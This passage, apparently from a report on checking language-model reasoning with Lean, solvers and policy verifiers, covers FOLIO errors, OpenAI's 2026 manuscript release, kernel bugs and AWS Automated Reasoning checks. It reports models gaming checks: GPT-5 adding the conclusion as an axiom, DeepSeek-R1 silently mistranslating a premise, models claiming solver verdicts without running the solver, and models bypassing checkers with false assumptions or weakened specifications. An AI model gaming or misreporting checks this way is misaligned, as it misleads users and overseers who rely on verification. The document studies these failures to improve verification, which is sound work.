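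| Contradiction | Charlie has two different years of birth. | Every conclusion passes. |

Mistranslation in this narrower sense covers any statement whose meaning changes in translation, for instance because the model confuses "some" with "every" or swaps two names. Many of these errors stop a proof from working, so only some count as gaming.

The researchers tested the models on 303 logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, and ran every test three times. In the one-pass design, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together, and could revise the code if Lean rejected it. In some tests the model could choose its answer, while in others the prompt told it to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another, though it could report failure. Some of these latter prompts also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

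Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in the one-pass design. When the models could choose their answers, 94–98% of their "true" and "false" answers were right. When the prompt told them which answer to prove, they reported failure in 40–76% of cases, depending on the test.

Claude Opus 4.5 then checked the translations behind 124 wrong answers from these tests and classified 29 as unfaithful. The unfaithful share was 35% when the prompt contained the hint (17 of 49) and 16% when it didn't (12 of 75). The hint may have contributed to some unfaithful translations, but the numbers are small.

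If a translation is faithful and Lean accepts a proof from it, the conclusion follows from the premises. Kim and colleagues treat the other 95 wrong answers as reassuring because the judge classified their translations as faithful. But a faithful translation with an accepted proof can lead to an answer marked wrong only if the answer key is wrong, the problem is faulty or ambiguous, or the model reported something other than what it had proved. Otherwise, the judge must have missed an unfaithful translation. The researchers checked 50 of its classifications by hand and found that it had missed errors in six. In one example from the study, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge missed the error.

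### Eight faulty problems

Testing whether models could prove each conclusion and its negation also exposed errors in FOLIO itself. Consistent premises can't prove both, so when a model proved both, either a translation was unfaithful or the problem itself was faulty. Kim and colleagues traced some of these conflicts to eight faulty problems.

Seven had contradictory premises. In three of them, the premises in the text are that everyone who works in student jobs needs to earn money, that Hannah works in student jobs, and that if Hannah needs to earn money, she doesn't need to earn money. In the other four, one premise is that James works in the lab, and the next is that he doesn't. The separate consistency check that Ganguly and colleagues require would have found all seven.

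In the eighth problem, Beijing is in northern China, and the solver must decide whether it is in southern China. The answer key has "uncertain", but Kim and colleagues argue that the answer should be "false". Unless the text states that no city is in both regions, their correction relies on that as an unstated premise, though almost any reader would accept it.

Eight of the 203 problems, about 4%, contained contradictions, enough to affect comparisons between methods that differ by only a few points on FOLIO. People had prepared and revised these problems, but the contradictions remained until a program tried to prove both answers.

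### Locking the translation before the proof

In the two-stage design, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. A second call to the same model received this code and the original problem, with instructions to supply the proof and leave the axioms unchanged.

GPT-5 nevertheless added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues excluded two of these runs because the problems were faulty, and had the judge classify the other 105. In 59 of them, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Another 17 added common knowledge, 13 added invented facts, and 12 created a contradiction. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after earlier attempts had failed, which suggests it did so as a last resort.

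DeepSeek-R1 changed the locked code in only two runs, but it made mistakes in the first stage, before the translation was locked. In one problem, the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The premises include no rule linking medals won in a place to medals won at an event held there.

GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't derive the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", apparently because it had identified the axiom as illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning included the observation that this reading would make the theorem trivial. The proof passed, the answer "true" matched the answer key, and the judge did not detect the change to the premise.

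A program that compares the code from the two stages can find every axiom that GPT-5 added. It can't detect the mistranslation in DeepSeek-R1's medal proof, because the code didn't change between stages. A test that scores only answers would also miss it, because the answer was right. Kim and colleagues therefore can't say how many such mistranslations there were.

Locking the translation also made the answers worse. On FOLIO, the share of GPT-5's "true" and "false" answers that were right fell from 93.8% to 70.5%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 93.9% to 78.2%. One reason may be that the second stage couldn't send a bad translation back for correction. A system that allowed this might keep the benefit of the comparison without losing as much accuracy, but Kim and colleagues didn't test one.

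### From the solver's result back to words

A language model often translates the solver's result back into natural language for the user, as in *Logic-LM*. This translation can also be wrong, and the model can report a result that no solver produced.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, found the second problem on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. A model translated a clause and a claim about it into formulas, then had to decide whether the claim followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither. The prompt told the model to run the solver, but the model gave a verdict without doing so. The researchers ran the formulas through Z3 themselves.

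| Model | Verdict reported by the model, correct | Verdict from Z3, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The exact figures need some caution. For DeepSeek, the published accuracy and error rates for the model's verdicts add up to about 110%.

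The models' verdicts were right more often than Z3's, partly because the models filled gaps in their own formulas with assumptions, as a reader would. Z3 also missed some correct answers because of faulty solver code. But a lawyer who reads that a solver has confirmed a claim will expect a proof, and in these cases there was none. The models' higher accuracy also hides gaps in the formulas that the real solver would have exposed.

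Errors seem to be rarer when a solver has already run and the model only has to report the result. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) gave five small open models a verified result and asked them to state the conclusion. With neutral prompts, the models reversed it in 4 of 240 cases, all four from Llama 3.1 8B. They reversed it far more often when the material contained planted misleading text.

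Huang and Deng recommend that an ordinary program derive the conclusion directly from the solver's result. In Charlie's case, "unsat" would always produce the sentence "The conclusion follows from the premises". This is easy and eliminates this kind of error. A model can still explain the result, as long as the explanation can't replace it.

### Back-translation

It is harder to ensure that the translation into formulas is correct. One proposal is to translate the formulas back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. This could work well for the cubic proof, because the Lean version would translate back to (x − 1)²(x + 1), and a reader could see that the original has (x − 1)(x + 1)².

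Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would have to make sure that the back-translation was faithful and that the two arguments matched, so there would still be a translation to check. This is a good reason not to treat back-translation as a guarantee, but the method may still catch many errors, since comparing two English texts may be much easier than comparing English with Lean. Their objection isn't based on measurement, and the case for back-translation also needs a count of how many known mistranslations it exposes.

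The method would probably fail most often when the back-translator paraphrases the formal statement instead of translating it literally. A literal translation of the textbook example would be "the smallest such number, or 0 if there is none", which reveals the default value. If the back-translator shortened this to "the smallest such number", it would match the textbook and hide the mistake.

### Several independent translations

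*SymDiag* (2026) describes a system that translates a chain of thought twice, independently, and flags the steps where the two translations conflict. This is meant to separate errors in the reasoning from errors in the translation.

When Kim and colleagues ran the two-stage design three times, all three runs gave the same answer on only 61–72% of problems. In one problem, "someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about some person in one run and about every person in another. Comparing the runs would flag this mistake, but it would also flag roughly three in ten problems or more, and a person would have to sort them out.

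Repeated translations by one model can't expose a misreading that the model makes every time, but comparing translations from two models may. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated the sentence about the Tokyo medals differently, so comparing their formulas would have revealed DeepSeek-R1's mistake, which the judge missed. But two models can share a misreading, as happened with the two programs for the satellite catalogue described earlier.

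### Reviewing the statement

In mathematics, a person can review just the formal statement of a theorem and the definitions it depends on, and leave the proof to Lean. This saves a great deal of work when the proof is long. For example, someone who only wants to know whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is true can ignore the differences between the lemmas. The definitions need as much attention as the statement, because a default value like the one in the textbook example can change what the theorem means.

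Having models do the review is cheaper but less reliable. In the spring of 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with models doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. One looked at a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as translated, and couldn't find a translation without a fatal error. These comments come from an online discussion and don't give an error rate for the whole project, but they show that many mistranslations passed the models' review.

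Human reviewers are fallible too. When Wang and colleagues had two people label the contract examples, the two agreed on only 81% of them. Most of their disagreements were about whether a claim followed from the clause or needed a further assumption. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The clause doesn't require the agreement to state that purpose, so it is unclear whether it forbids every use except those the agreement states. Translators face the same choice when they decide which assumptions are part of a text's meaning, and reviewers who disagree about those assumptions will also disagree about whether a formalization is faithful.

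Reviewing the statement saves less work for ordinary arguments, where most of the translation is premises and the proof may take only a few lines. It also can't show that a written proof is correct. In the cubic example, a reviewer would rightly have approved the formal statement and still missed the wrong factorization.

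## Machine-written mathematics and its formal proofs in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by a model it had not released, along with Lean proofs of some of the results. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of an error. The release contains machine-written research both with and without formal proofs, so it offers some evidence about whether the proofs made a difference, although nobody planned it as an experiment.

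### What OpenAI published

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave an AI model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. These results form 372 groups of related papers. One group claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open question in theoretical computer science, and another claims a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

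Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model worked mostly from a single prompt, with instructions to present a full solution even if the problem was open. A model with those instructions may write something that looks like a solution even when it hasn't found one. A person or program therefore had to filter out the bad answers before publication, leaving the 722 manuscripts.

OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it has formalized "many of the proofs" in Lean and will add more. The repository lists about 42% of the main results as formalized, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half of the results were released without full verification. The two figures don't quite match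 and may count different things, such as main results in one case and manuscripts in the other.

OpenAI had set itself a higher standard in August, when it said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped formalize the model's proofs in Lean and that the company took responsibility for their correctness. OpenAI describes the October manuscripts as raw research data and warns that some of the unformalized results may contain errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

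The share with Lean proofs may also vary a great deal between fields. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own subject and found seven relevant and only one checked in Lean. If he meant one of the 30, number theory is far below the average of 42%, at which about 13 would have Lean proofs. If he meant one of the seven, the difference could be due to chance.

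### One sign error, three papers

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and, in one case, updating a citation.

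Lean is good at catching mistakes like sign errors, since anyone formalizing the argument line by line would have to stop at the false step. A model whose only goal is to get Lean to accept the theorem might find a different proof, as GPT-6 Astra did with the cubic polynomial, but only if the theorem is true.

Lean also makes it harder for an error to spread from one paper to the next. Townsend was not surprised that this error spread, since mathematicians routinely build on a published result without rechecking its proof. In Lean, a file that uses an earlier theorem must import it with its proof. If the proof has a gap, the author must mark the gap or add the missing claim as an axiom, and a standard command lists every such assumption behind a theorem. The two dependent papers could still have stated their results in Lean, but a reader could have seen that those results rested on something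 unproved.

Mowshowitz reports that the withdrawn papers did not have complete Lean proofs, as one would expect. The case of the 14 revised papers is less clear. A paper with a Lean proof can still need repairs to its written argument, because the Lean proof may take another route. A correction to its main theorem would be more worrying, because it would mean that the statement Lean accepted differed from the written one.

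Accounts also differ on how serious the revisions were. OpenAI's list sounds fairly mild, but according to Infobae, The Conversation, a news site written by academics, reported that some of the corrected papers had contained flaws that invalidated their conclusions. Both descriptions can be right. For example, if a theorem holds only for positive numbers but the paper states it for all numbers, the conclusion is false as written, and adding one "clearer hypothesis" fixes it.

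### Who found the faults

OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg, but Scientific American credited outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, according to Infobae. Mathematicians certainly began reading the papers quickly. Peter Woit's blog post *Slopocalypse*, which he updated soon after the release, relays social media reports that some of the proofs were wrong. Outsiders may have noticed the sign error and an audit then traced it to the dependent papers, or the two may have found it separately.

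None of these accounts credits Lean with finding the error. An internal audit could have included attempts to formalize the papers, in which case Lean might have helped, but it could equally have consisted of people or models rereading them. If experts found the error by reading, they used trained judgement to catch, within a day, a mistake that OpenAI had missed in its checks before publication.

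The day-one count is also a poor estimate of the errors in the release. The three withdrawn papers are 0.4% of the total, and the withdrawn and revised papers together are 2.4%. Both figures can only rise as people read more of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority of papers, which have no Lean proof. Some papers may go unread for a long time, and a wrong proof that nobody can follow is hard to refute. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his own favourite problems.

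At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. OpenAI has said it will keep adding formalizations and corrections to the repository and will withdraw any manuscript it can't fix.

### Why the two groups are not comparable

The three withdrawals, all of papers without Lean proofs, are weak evidence that formalization made a difference, because they came from one error and so count as one event. If errors were equally common in results with and without Lean proofs, the first error found would still have had about a 58% chance of being in a result without one, because there are more of those. Even three separate errors would all have been in such results about 20% of the time.

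A larger number of errors would not settle the question either, because nobody assigned papers to the two groups at random. Lean's mathematical library covers some fields thoroughly and others hardly at all. A short proof in a well-covered field is easier to formalize than a long one in a field where someone must first define the basic objects. Short proofs in familiar fields probably contain fewer errors to begin with, so the formalized group could look better even if formalizing had caught nothing. Experts who know that Lean has accepted a theorem may also spend less time checking the paper for mistakes.

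Another bias would lead readers to underestimate Lean. If someone at OpenAI tried to formalize a proof before the release and discovered that it was wrong, the company would presumably have repaired the manuscript or left it out. Either way, the published collection would not show that Lean had caught the error. By the company's own count, the collection omits thousands of attempted problems, and some of those may have had a convincing proof that failed only when a model tried to write it in Lean. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, for the sake of open science. Publishing them would also help to show how useful the formal checks are.

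OpenAI could still turn the release into a useful test. All of the manuscripts passed whatever review it used to select them. If that review consisted mainly of models judging the proofs, any remaining errors are ones the models missed, and the formal checker should be tested on those. The company could choose unformalized papers at random, try to formalize each one, and report which attempts succeeded, which exposed an error and which it abandoned. The share with an error would show how often the review had failed. Abandoned attempts would be hard to interpret, since the proof could be wrong or the library could just lack what the proof needs.

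### Errors that formalizing has exposed in human proofs

Proofs written by people have been formalized for longer, and in some cases this clearly exposed a mistake. In October 2023 Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, was teaching himself Lean by formalizing his new paper, *A Maclaurin type inequality*. Maclaurin's inequality compares certain averages of products of non-negative numbers, and Tao had proved a version that also allows negative ones.

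One step in the paper used an expression with n − k − 1 in a denominator, where n is how many numbers there are and k is how many are multiplied together. For k = 2, Lean required a proof that this denominator, n − 3, was greater than zero, but Tao knew only that n was greater than 2. The argument fails when n = 3 because the denominator is zero. Tao repaired the proof by using a cruder method for small values of n, and the theorem still held.

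Lean's library defines division by zero to give zero, so the expression alone would not have caused an error. Lean exposed the mistake because a later step used a rule that holds only for positive numbers, and Lean requires a proof that the rule applies. Most readers of such an argument think of large n, so they would have no reason to question that line.

The other example is an error that peer review missed. In 2013 Vladimir Shchur published a theorem on how far a nearly straight path can stray from the shortest path in certain curved spaces. Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in the proof while formalizing the subject in Isabelle, another proof assistant. He and Shchur then wrote *A corrected quantitative version of the Morse lemma* (2019), which repairs the proof and comes with a formal check of the theorem.

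In both cases the theorem was true and only the proof was wrong. This is common, since good mathematicians often have reasons beyond the written proof to believe a result. It may be less common with a model told to produce a full solution whether or not it has found one.

Cases like these are weak evidence of how often formalizing exposes a mistake, because people are more likely to report it when it does. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a proof he was not entirely sure of. A group of Lean users finished the check in 2022 and found the proof correct apart from small imprecisions. The check was useful because it removed Scholze's doubt, but it does not count as catching an error.

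Some of the benefit may also come from the slow, detailed reading that formalizing requires of people. Tao's example suggests that the checker itself also helps, because Lean required a particular fact at one step, and that fact was false. The Lean proofs that OpenAI publishes are written by models, so no person needs to have read the argument slowly, and any benefit has to come from the checker.

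### What the kernel does

The reliability of a Lean proof depends on the kernel, the program that checks it. Lean treats a proof as an object that the kernel can inspect. A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if p, then q" is a procedure that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. To check a theorem, the kernel works out what the object proves and compares that with the theorem's statement.

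People and models seldom write proof objects by hand. They give commands such as "simplify this" or "try induction", and large, complicated programs build the object from those commands. The programs can have bugs, and the model can make mistakes. These errors normally do no harm, because the proof assistant's kernel checks the finished object and rejects it if any step is invalid.

The kernel has no such safeguard. It also can't be as simple as the description suggests, because comparing two statements may involve computation. For example, the kernel has to add to confirm that a proof about 2 + 2 is also a proof about 4. Real proofs need very large computations, so the programmers build in shortcuts, and each shortcut has to give the same answer as the slow method.

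A Lean proof can also rely on much more trusted code than the kernel. Lean lets users settle a long calculation by running compiled code, and the theorem then depends on the compiler as well. The command that lists a theorem's assumptions also shows this dependence, so anyone who receives a Lean proof from a company should run that command.

### A "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure on any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Computers have confirmed the conjecture for every number up to more than a hundred billion billion, but nobody has proved it.

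In July 2026, Lean accepted a "disproof" of a conjecture because of a fault in its checker, so the proof is not evidence against the conjecture. A second checker also accepted it. Lean has since been repaired.

A fault in a kernel can let through far more than one false theorem. If it allows a user to prove a contradiction, the user can go on to prove anything. Disproving a famous conjecture is then only one way to expose the fault, which might also let someone prove the same conjecture.

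Mathematicians are more likely to notice a faulty proof when its conclusion surprises them. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture goes against a huge amount of computation and what most mathematicians expect, so they would look for an error. Far fewer people would have looked if a faulty kernel had accepted a technical lemma that everyone already believed. Students in the belief-bias experiments likewise examined the logic mainly when they disliked the conclusion.

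Rocq's kernel has had faults too, and people have found some of them with the help of a language model. Before models could help, people were already finding about one critical bug a year in Coq, as Rocq was then called, according to *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) by Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues. The paper attributes these bugs to the implementation rather than the theory behind it. An efficient checker is complicated, and parts of its code rely on unwritten assumptions that a later change can break.

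One critical bug a year in a proof checker has probably mattered little for proofs written by people. Such bugs tend to need odd constructions that nobody would write while trying in good faith to prove a theorem.

Models could change this. A developer who trains a model by rewarding every proof that the kernel accepts also rewards any proof that gets through because of a bug. If one of the model's millions of attempts happens to exploit a bug, training makes similar attempts more likely, even without any intention to cheat. A record built up from human proofs is then a poor guide to the risk. But developers can also use a model to find bugs and fix them first, and the Rocq discoveries suggest that this works.

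### What a second kernel adds

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built one of the first proof checkers in the late 1960s, wanted the trusted part to be small enough that sceptics could write their own. Lean follows this idea by letting users export a finished proof to a file that a different program can check. A user who distrusts Lean's kernel can run one that somebody else wrote instead of reading the code for Lean's.

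How independent two kernels are depends on who wrote them and how. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* is a Lean kernel written in Lean. According to its documentation, the code derives directly from Lean's original kernel, so it probably has some of the same bugs and isn't really an independent implementation. It may still catch mistakes in the parts Carneiro rewrote. Another kernel, *nanoda*, is written in Rust, which at least rules out a fault in the original's compiled code.

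| Where the fault is | Will a second kernel expose it? |
|---|---|
| A slip in the code of one kernel | Yes, if its authors wrote their own code for that part |
| Code or a shortcut that one kernel took from the other | No |
| The rules of the logic that both kernels implement | No |
| The program that exports the proof to a file | Often not, since both kernels read the same file |
| A formal statement that doesn't match the paper | No |

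Two kernels can also wrongly accept the same proof because each has its own bug. This would be very unlikely if proofs came from honest mathematicians, but it is less so if someone, or a model in training, keeps trying until both kernels accept. Such a search selects for proofs that get past both, so the two failures are no longer independent. The second acceptance of the Collatz "disproof" shows at least that two checkers can agree and both be wrong.

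Sozeau and colleagues tried another approach. They wrote a checker for a large part of Coq and proved, in Coq, that it follows the published rules. This addresses coding errors in the checker, the most common kind of fault, but it can't show that the rules themselves are free of contradiction. Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so Sozeau and colleagues had to assume a property of the rules that implies consistency. They also relied on Coq's existing kernel to check their proof, so some trust in a program is still needed.

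### Which doubt matters most

Woit asks whether anyone can trust the Lean proofs in OpenAI's release, given that the Navier–Stokes code and paper did not match. This mismatch is a translation problem, which no kernel would detect, however many people ran it. Translation deserves more attention from users than the kernel does, because critical kernel faults have turned up about once a year in a widely used system, while studies of translation find dozens of errors.

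Kernel faults are also much easier to recover from. After developers repair one, anyone can run the old proofs again, and a proof that depended on the fault will fail. The Lean code in the October release is public, so a sceptic can test it on the repaired kernel and on an independent one without understanding the mathematics. The papers without Lean proofs can't be rechecked this way. If a mathematician discovers that a certain kind of argument is unreliable, people have to reread every paper that might have used it.

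A reliable kernel will matter most for proofs that are too long for people to read. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do. The committee says it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof.

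A Lean proof accepted by several independent kernels would be largely convincing, provided that its definition of a Yang–Mills theory is strong enough. If the definition is too weak, the kernels will correctly accept a proof of a much easier statement.

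## Formal checks on company rules and program code

People can sometimes write the formal rules before a model answers anything. An airline's refund policy stays the same from one customer to the next, and a programmer can state what a program must do before a model writes it. Someone can then review the formal version once instead of reviewing a new translation for every argument.

### From a policy document to formulas

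Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

A language model goes through the policy document piece by piece and turns its statements into variables and rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that an employee is eligible for parental leave if they are full-time and have worked for more than 12 months. Each variable also has an English description, which guides later translations. "How long the employee has worked" may be too vague. A better description specifies months, so that the models translate "2 years" as 24.

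People who know the policy then review the result. They don't have to read formulas, because the service uses fixed templates to print the rules as "if … then" sentences. No model paraphrases the rules, so a mistake can't be hidden that way. A program looks for contradictory rules, and the solver generates test cases for the reviewers to judge. The review can still take a lot of work, since one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules.

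An and colleagues reviewed Ryanair's refund policy this way. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and makes exceptions much later, such as for passengers denied boarding. The model had turned both passages into rules without exceptions, so a passenger denied boarding was both entitled to a refund and not entitled to one. A test question about such a passenger exposed the contradiction. Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for a delay of five hours or more, but a solver can't determine whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim it, because the policy doesn't make that clear.

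### How an answer gets its verdict

Three language models separately translate a customer's question and the chatbot's answer into facts and claims. For example, "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months" becomes two facts, and "yes, you are eligible" becomes a claim. By default, all three translations must agree in meaning before the solver tests the claim against the rules. The check can return seven different verdicts.

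| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows. | Full-time, 18 months, so eligible |
| Invalid | The rules contradict the claim. | Full-time, 18 months, so not eligible |
| Satisfiable | The rules leave the claim open. | Full-time, so eligible |
| Impossible | The facts or the rules conflict. | Both full-time and part-time |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree. | "Can they take leave?" |
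| No translations | The policy has no variables for the text. | A question about the weather |
| Too complex | The text or the arithmetic exceeds the limits. | A reply with hundreds of linked claims |

Whether a claim is "invalid" or "satisfiable" can depend on how the translator reads the policy. An and colleagues' instructions to model judges give the policy "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave" and treat a claim that someone qualifies after three months as invalid. Under the if-then rule in AWS's documentation, the claim would only be satisfiable, because the rule doesn't exclude employees with less service. Most readers would take the policy to cover only employees with that much service, but a translator has to write the "only" into the formula.

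An and colleagues also give an example of an error that the solver caught and two models missed. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this isn't enough to visit a park in the low season. With the normal 40% discount, the visit costs $35.75 after fees and tax. But visitors can buy $15 of credit for $9, and although using credit reduces the discount to 25%, it lowers the total to $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer because they assumed the smaller discount would make credit a bad deal and didn't calculate the price.

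The solver found the cheaper combination, but its verdict was "satisfiable". The formulas treat the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visitor, so the answer is true with no credits and false with fifteen. But the visitor can choose the number, so the chatbot's answer is wrong. The "satisfiable" verdict would still stop the answer from passing, but a user who read it as "possibly right" would be misled.

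A valid verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS warns that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service reports its findings but doesn't block anything, so the customer's application has to act on them.

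### What the 99% measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) doesn't define "verification accuracy" or name a test set. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The research paper reports that the service detects a very different share of correct responses.

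An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4%, which they define as

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all decisions).

This is different from the soundness of an argument. The test set paired questions about published documents with answers from human annotators. It also included wrong answers, made by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. In total there were 377 valid answers and 186 others. Each answer was run three times, with policies that nobody had reviewed, which gave 1,689 decisions.

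| Checker | Right answers approved, of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Wrong share of approvals | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| AWS service, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Three model judgments, all agreeing | 366 (32.4%) | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 (55.0%) | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |

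The service approved about 11% of all answers. The other 89% include answers it rejected and answers it couldn't decide on, but the published results don't separate the two. Its accuracy, meaning the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and one that approved 11% of the answers at random would still reach about 96.5%. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can score higher on their measure by withholding approval, so they also report the share of right answers approved. The service's approvals were wrong slightly less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but chance could explain the difference. Most of the service's lead in soundness comes from approving far fewer answers.

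By the same figures, if Sonnet had checked the answers first, 49 wrong ones would have passed. The service approved only 10 wrong answers in total, so it would have flagged at least 39 of the 49, or 80%. But it would also have flagged at least 453 of the 622 right answers that Sonnet approved, so at most one in ten of these flagged answers would have been wrong. The wrong answers were also produced by mechanical alteration, and An and colleagues note that real models may make different mistakes.

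They argue that a low approval rate is acceptable in regulated industries because the chatbot can revise an answer that fails or pass the question to a person. On human-reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. However, the service itself determined which answers were valid, and VeriCoT's revisions showed that a higher pass rate need not mean better answers. On the research questions, ten rounds raised the share from 10.5% to 23.6%. The published scores imply that the model judges rejected about four in ten of the answers the service approved after those rounds. Some of those rejections were probably mistakes, since the same judges rejected most correct answers in the main test.

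Repeated revision did show one clear strength of the solver, which rarely accepted unsupported answers. The collection includes 14 questions that the documents don't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, the service approved an answer to one of them, compared with nine for the three agreeing judgments and all 14 for the other model-based methods. A model can evidently keep rewriting an unsupported answer until another model accepts it.

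Human review of the policy also helped. On 62 test answers about Ryanair's refunds, several hours of review raised the share of right answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two to none. The reviewers had used some of those tests while revising the rules, so the result probably overstates how well the reviewed policy works. The main test data aren't public, and there appears to be no published independent test of the service.

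Research on related systems suggests that some of the benefit comes from stating the rules clearly. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a system for checking contracts, reports that more explicit rules raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. Separating the facts from the rules may also help. In *PL-Guard* (Chatterji and Wang, 2026), a model estimated which facts held in a conversation, and a program applied hand-written rules to them. Unsafe replies fell from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% for a model judge. But a guard that blocked every reply would score zero, so interpreting this result also requires knowing how many harmless replies the system blocked.

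Translation is easier when the system checks actions instead of answers. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a check on each action that an AI agent proposes, such as issuing a refund. The agent already submits the action in a structured form, so no model has to interpret a paragraph of English each time. The check still depends on a faithful translation of the policy and correct facts about the customer.

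### Programs with proofs

Program code is already in a formal language. To verify it, someone writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and a checker tests a proof that the program meets it for every permitted input. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which a model has to write a program that adds two binary numbers. The specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and to represent the sum of the two inputs, but it doesn't prescribe a method.

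Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models thousands of such tasks in three languages. Dafny and Verus use solvers to find much of the proof, while in Lean the model has to supply more of it. The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
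| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

These are 2025 models, and progress had been fast. On an older Dafny test, where the program already exists and the model only has to complete the proof, the best single result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89%.

A bad specification can let a faulty program through, whereas a failed proof only wastes time. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of the verified programs, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. So for roughly a quarter of these programs, the proof was correct but didn't establish the intended requirement. For example, a specification for sorting that only requires the output to be in order would accept a program that always returns an empty list. Many of the faulty specifications came from models translating tasks between languages, so carefully written specifications should be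 faulty less often.

The researchers also had to stop models from bypassing the checker. In these languages, a model can insert a command that assumes something false, which lets any proof succeed, or it can replace the specification with one that is always true. A program can easily detect both if the specification is fixed in advance.

### The verified compression library

In early 2026 a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved properties of the new version, lean-zip. De Moura (2026), the chief architect of Lean, describes the result in *Lean* as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

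One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. This is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't cover larger inputs. Taken alone, it also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so two functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy it. Other proofs cover more of the compression method.

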